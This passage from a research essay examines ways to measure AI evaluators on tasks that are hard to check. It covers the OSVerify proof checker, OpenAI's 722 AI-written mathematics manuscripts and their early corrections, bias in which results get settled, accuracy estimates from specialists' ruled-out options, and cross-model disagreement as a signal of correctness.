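Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used solutions to First Proof problems to test evaluators directly. In their system, OSVerify, a model splits a proof into parts and lists possible errors in the whole proof and in each part. A second model then checks each possible error 16 times. OSVerify rejects the proof if the second model judges any one error serious often enough.

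The next table shows the percentage of wrong solutions each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of correct ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b. Putnam100 contains problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. For the last row, the team trained the second-stage model on graded contest and olympiad proofs.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
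|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Training raised the rejection rate by 19 points on the Putnam problems but only 4 on the research problems. If 10 of every 100 solutions are correct, experts using the trained version would read about 2 Putnam solutions or about 4.6 research solutions for each correct one they find. An evaluator trained on contest proofs was still useful on research proofs, but much less so than we would expect from its contest score.

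The Putnam score may be too high. The correct solutions in that set were official ones written by people, while the wrong ones were written by AI models, so an evaluator could tell them apart partly by style. The research solutions also differ from the Putnam ones in length and subject, so the drop can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

The labels for these tests existed before the evaluator ran, although it did not see them. Nie and colleagues also set each method's cut-off using the correct solutions in the test set, which nobody could do on a task with no known correct solutions. They also describe running OSVerify, with a stronger model, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI before experts judged its reports, which is the better order. It reported mistakes in all 11, and the experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, though the main conclusions survived after revision. This is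 good evidence that OSVerify's error reports are worth checking. It doesn't show how many errors OSVerify missed, because the experts checked only the mistakes it reported.

### Open problems and the 722 manuscripts

Unsolved research problems would match uncheckable tasks more closely than First Proof, whose contributors already had proofs. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On the website that lists the problems, "open" means only that the maintainer doesn't know of a solution. Anyone who tests evaluators on Erdős problems, such as those in Epoch AI's FrontierMath set, therefore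 needs to search the literature first.

OpenAI published a much larger collection of unsettled work on 6 October 2026. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Many of the proofs come with a version that Lean can check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier set of ten OpenAI results.

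Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate because it counts only manuscripts in which OpenAI's own audit had found problems by then. According to the October reports, most of the claims were still awaiting independent review.

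No one seems to have published an evaluator's verdicts on the whole collection from before the corrections. In one informal example, from Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and it called at least one of the best-known "a serious hallucination". Mathematicians may eventually settle whether that was right, but a single verdict, chosen because it was striking, would reveal little about the model's accuracy.

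The collection could still support a proper test. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Researchers could run several evaluators on the original versions of the manuscripts that have no Lean proof, publish every verdict, and compare the verdicts with the experts' findings in later years. The evaluators would need to work without web access, since some corrections are already public.

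### Which tasks get settled

Waiting for answers also creates a selection problem. Wrong proofs may be settled sooner, because one error is enough to refute a proof, while confirming one means reading all of it. For example, if 80 of 100 manuscripts are right and 20 are wrong, experts might after a month have found errors in 10 of the wrong ones and fully confirmed 5 of the right ones. An evaluator that rejects everything would then be correct on 10 of the 15 settled manuscripts (67%), but on only 20% of all 100.

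Researchers can avoid this by choosing a random sample in advance and paying experts to settle every item in it. First Proof does something similar by having every submission refereed, so the selection happens earlier, when the organisers choose the problems. Contributors to the second batch had to have a complete proof of at most eight pages, and the organisers dropped two candidate problems that turned out to follow quickly from published work.

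However long the researchers wait, the sample will include only tasks that someone can settle. A research question that experts will still dispute in 20 years never counts for or against the evaluator. Also, by the time the answers arrive, developers may have replaced the evaluator and the generator whose work it judged.

### Estimating accuracy from wrong options

Specialists can sometimes rule out wrong answers even when nobody can give the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

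Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that field. If the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI system avoided the option that was ruled out. If q is the share of these questions on which it did, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

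Suppose each question has four options, and the system avoids the ruled-out option on 900 of 1,000 questions. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, and the system chose that option on 10% of the questions, so it was probably wrong on about 30%.

Each of these labels carries less information than a full answer. In this example, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 ordinary labels. To be as precise as one ordinary label takes

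1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

labels of the weaker kind, which is about 3.9 here. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would take 71. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the accuracy estimated from ruled-out options was 90.6%, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. But the researchers generated the specialists' judgements from the answer key, so the experiment tests the mathematics but not whether real specialists judge correctly. The formula also magnifies mistakes in ruling out options. If 5% of the ruled-out options in the example were right, q would fall from 0.90 to 0.87 and the estimated accuracy from 70% to 61%.

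The method needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and an unsolved research question usually has no such list. It also can't directly score an evaluator that only says "correct" or "incorrect", because ruling out one of two options reveals the answer. It could measure how often an evaluator picks the right option from a longer list, such as the likely causes of a fault in a large program. The engineers responsible for each component could then say whether the fault was theirs.

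### Disagreement between models

Another approach uses a second AI system and no human labels. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Gorbett and Jana have one model answer a question and measure how improbable the answer is according to a second model. The second model only assigns a probability to each word or part of a word in the answer. The measure, called cross-model perplexity, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A one-word answer scores 2 if the second model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 50 if the probability is 0.02.

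On MMLU, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one about 73% of the time. A measure of the first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The gap was smaller on GSM8K's word problems, at 62% against 58%. A second model of similar ability could be enough on MMLU, as long as it came from a different family and made different mistakes.

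The method fails when the two models make the same mistakes. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the method scored 42%, worse than guessing, because the second model tended to assign higher probability to the first model's wrong answers than to its right ones.

Shared errors also limit what researchers can conclude from agreement. If two models disagree on 30% of questions, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. But agreement sets no upper limit on error, because two models that always agree could both be perfect or both be wrong on the same 40% of questions. On an uncheckable task, the two may well have learned the same mistakes from the same human writing.

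### What to report

A study that uses a difficulty split as evidence about uncheckable tasks should report:

- the results at each difficulty level, with the number of items
- the size of the difficulty gap, and whether the measure describes solving problems or judging solutions
- who or what wrote the solutions, and whether the right and wrong ones came from the same writers
- the answer format, and what an output had to achieve to count as correct
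- how the researchers checked for contamination, with the release dates of the models and the test items
- the population of tasks the claim is about, and how those tasks differ from the ones tested
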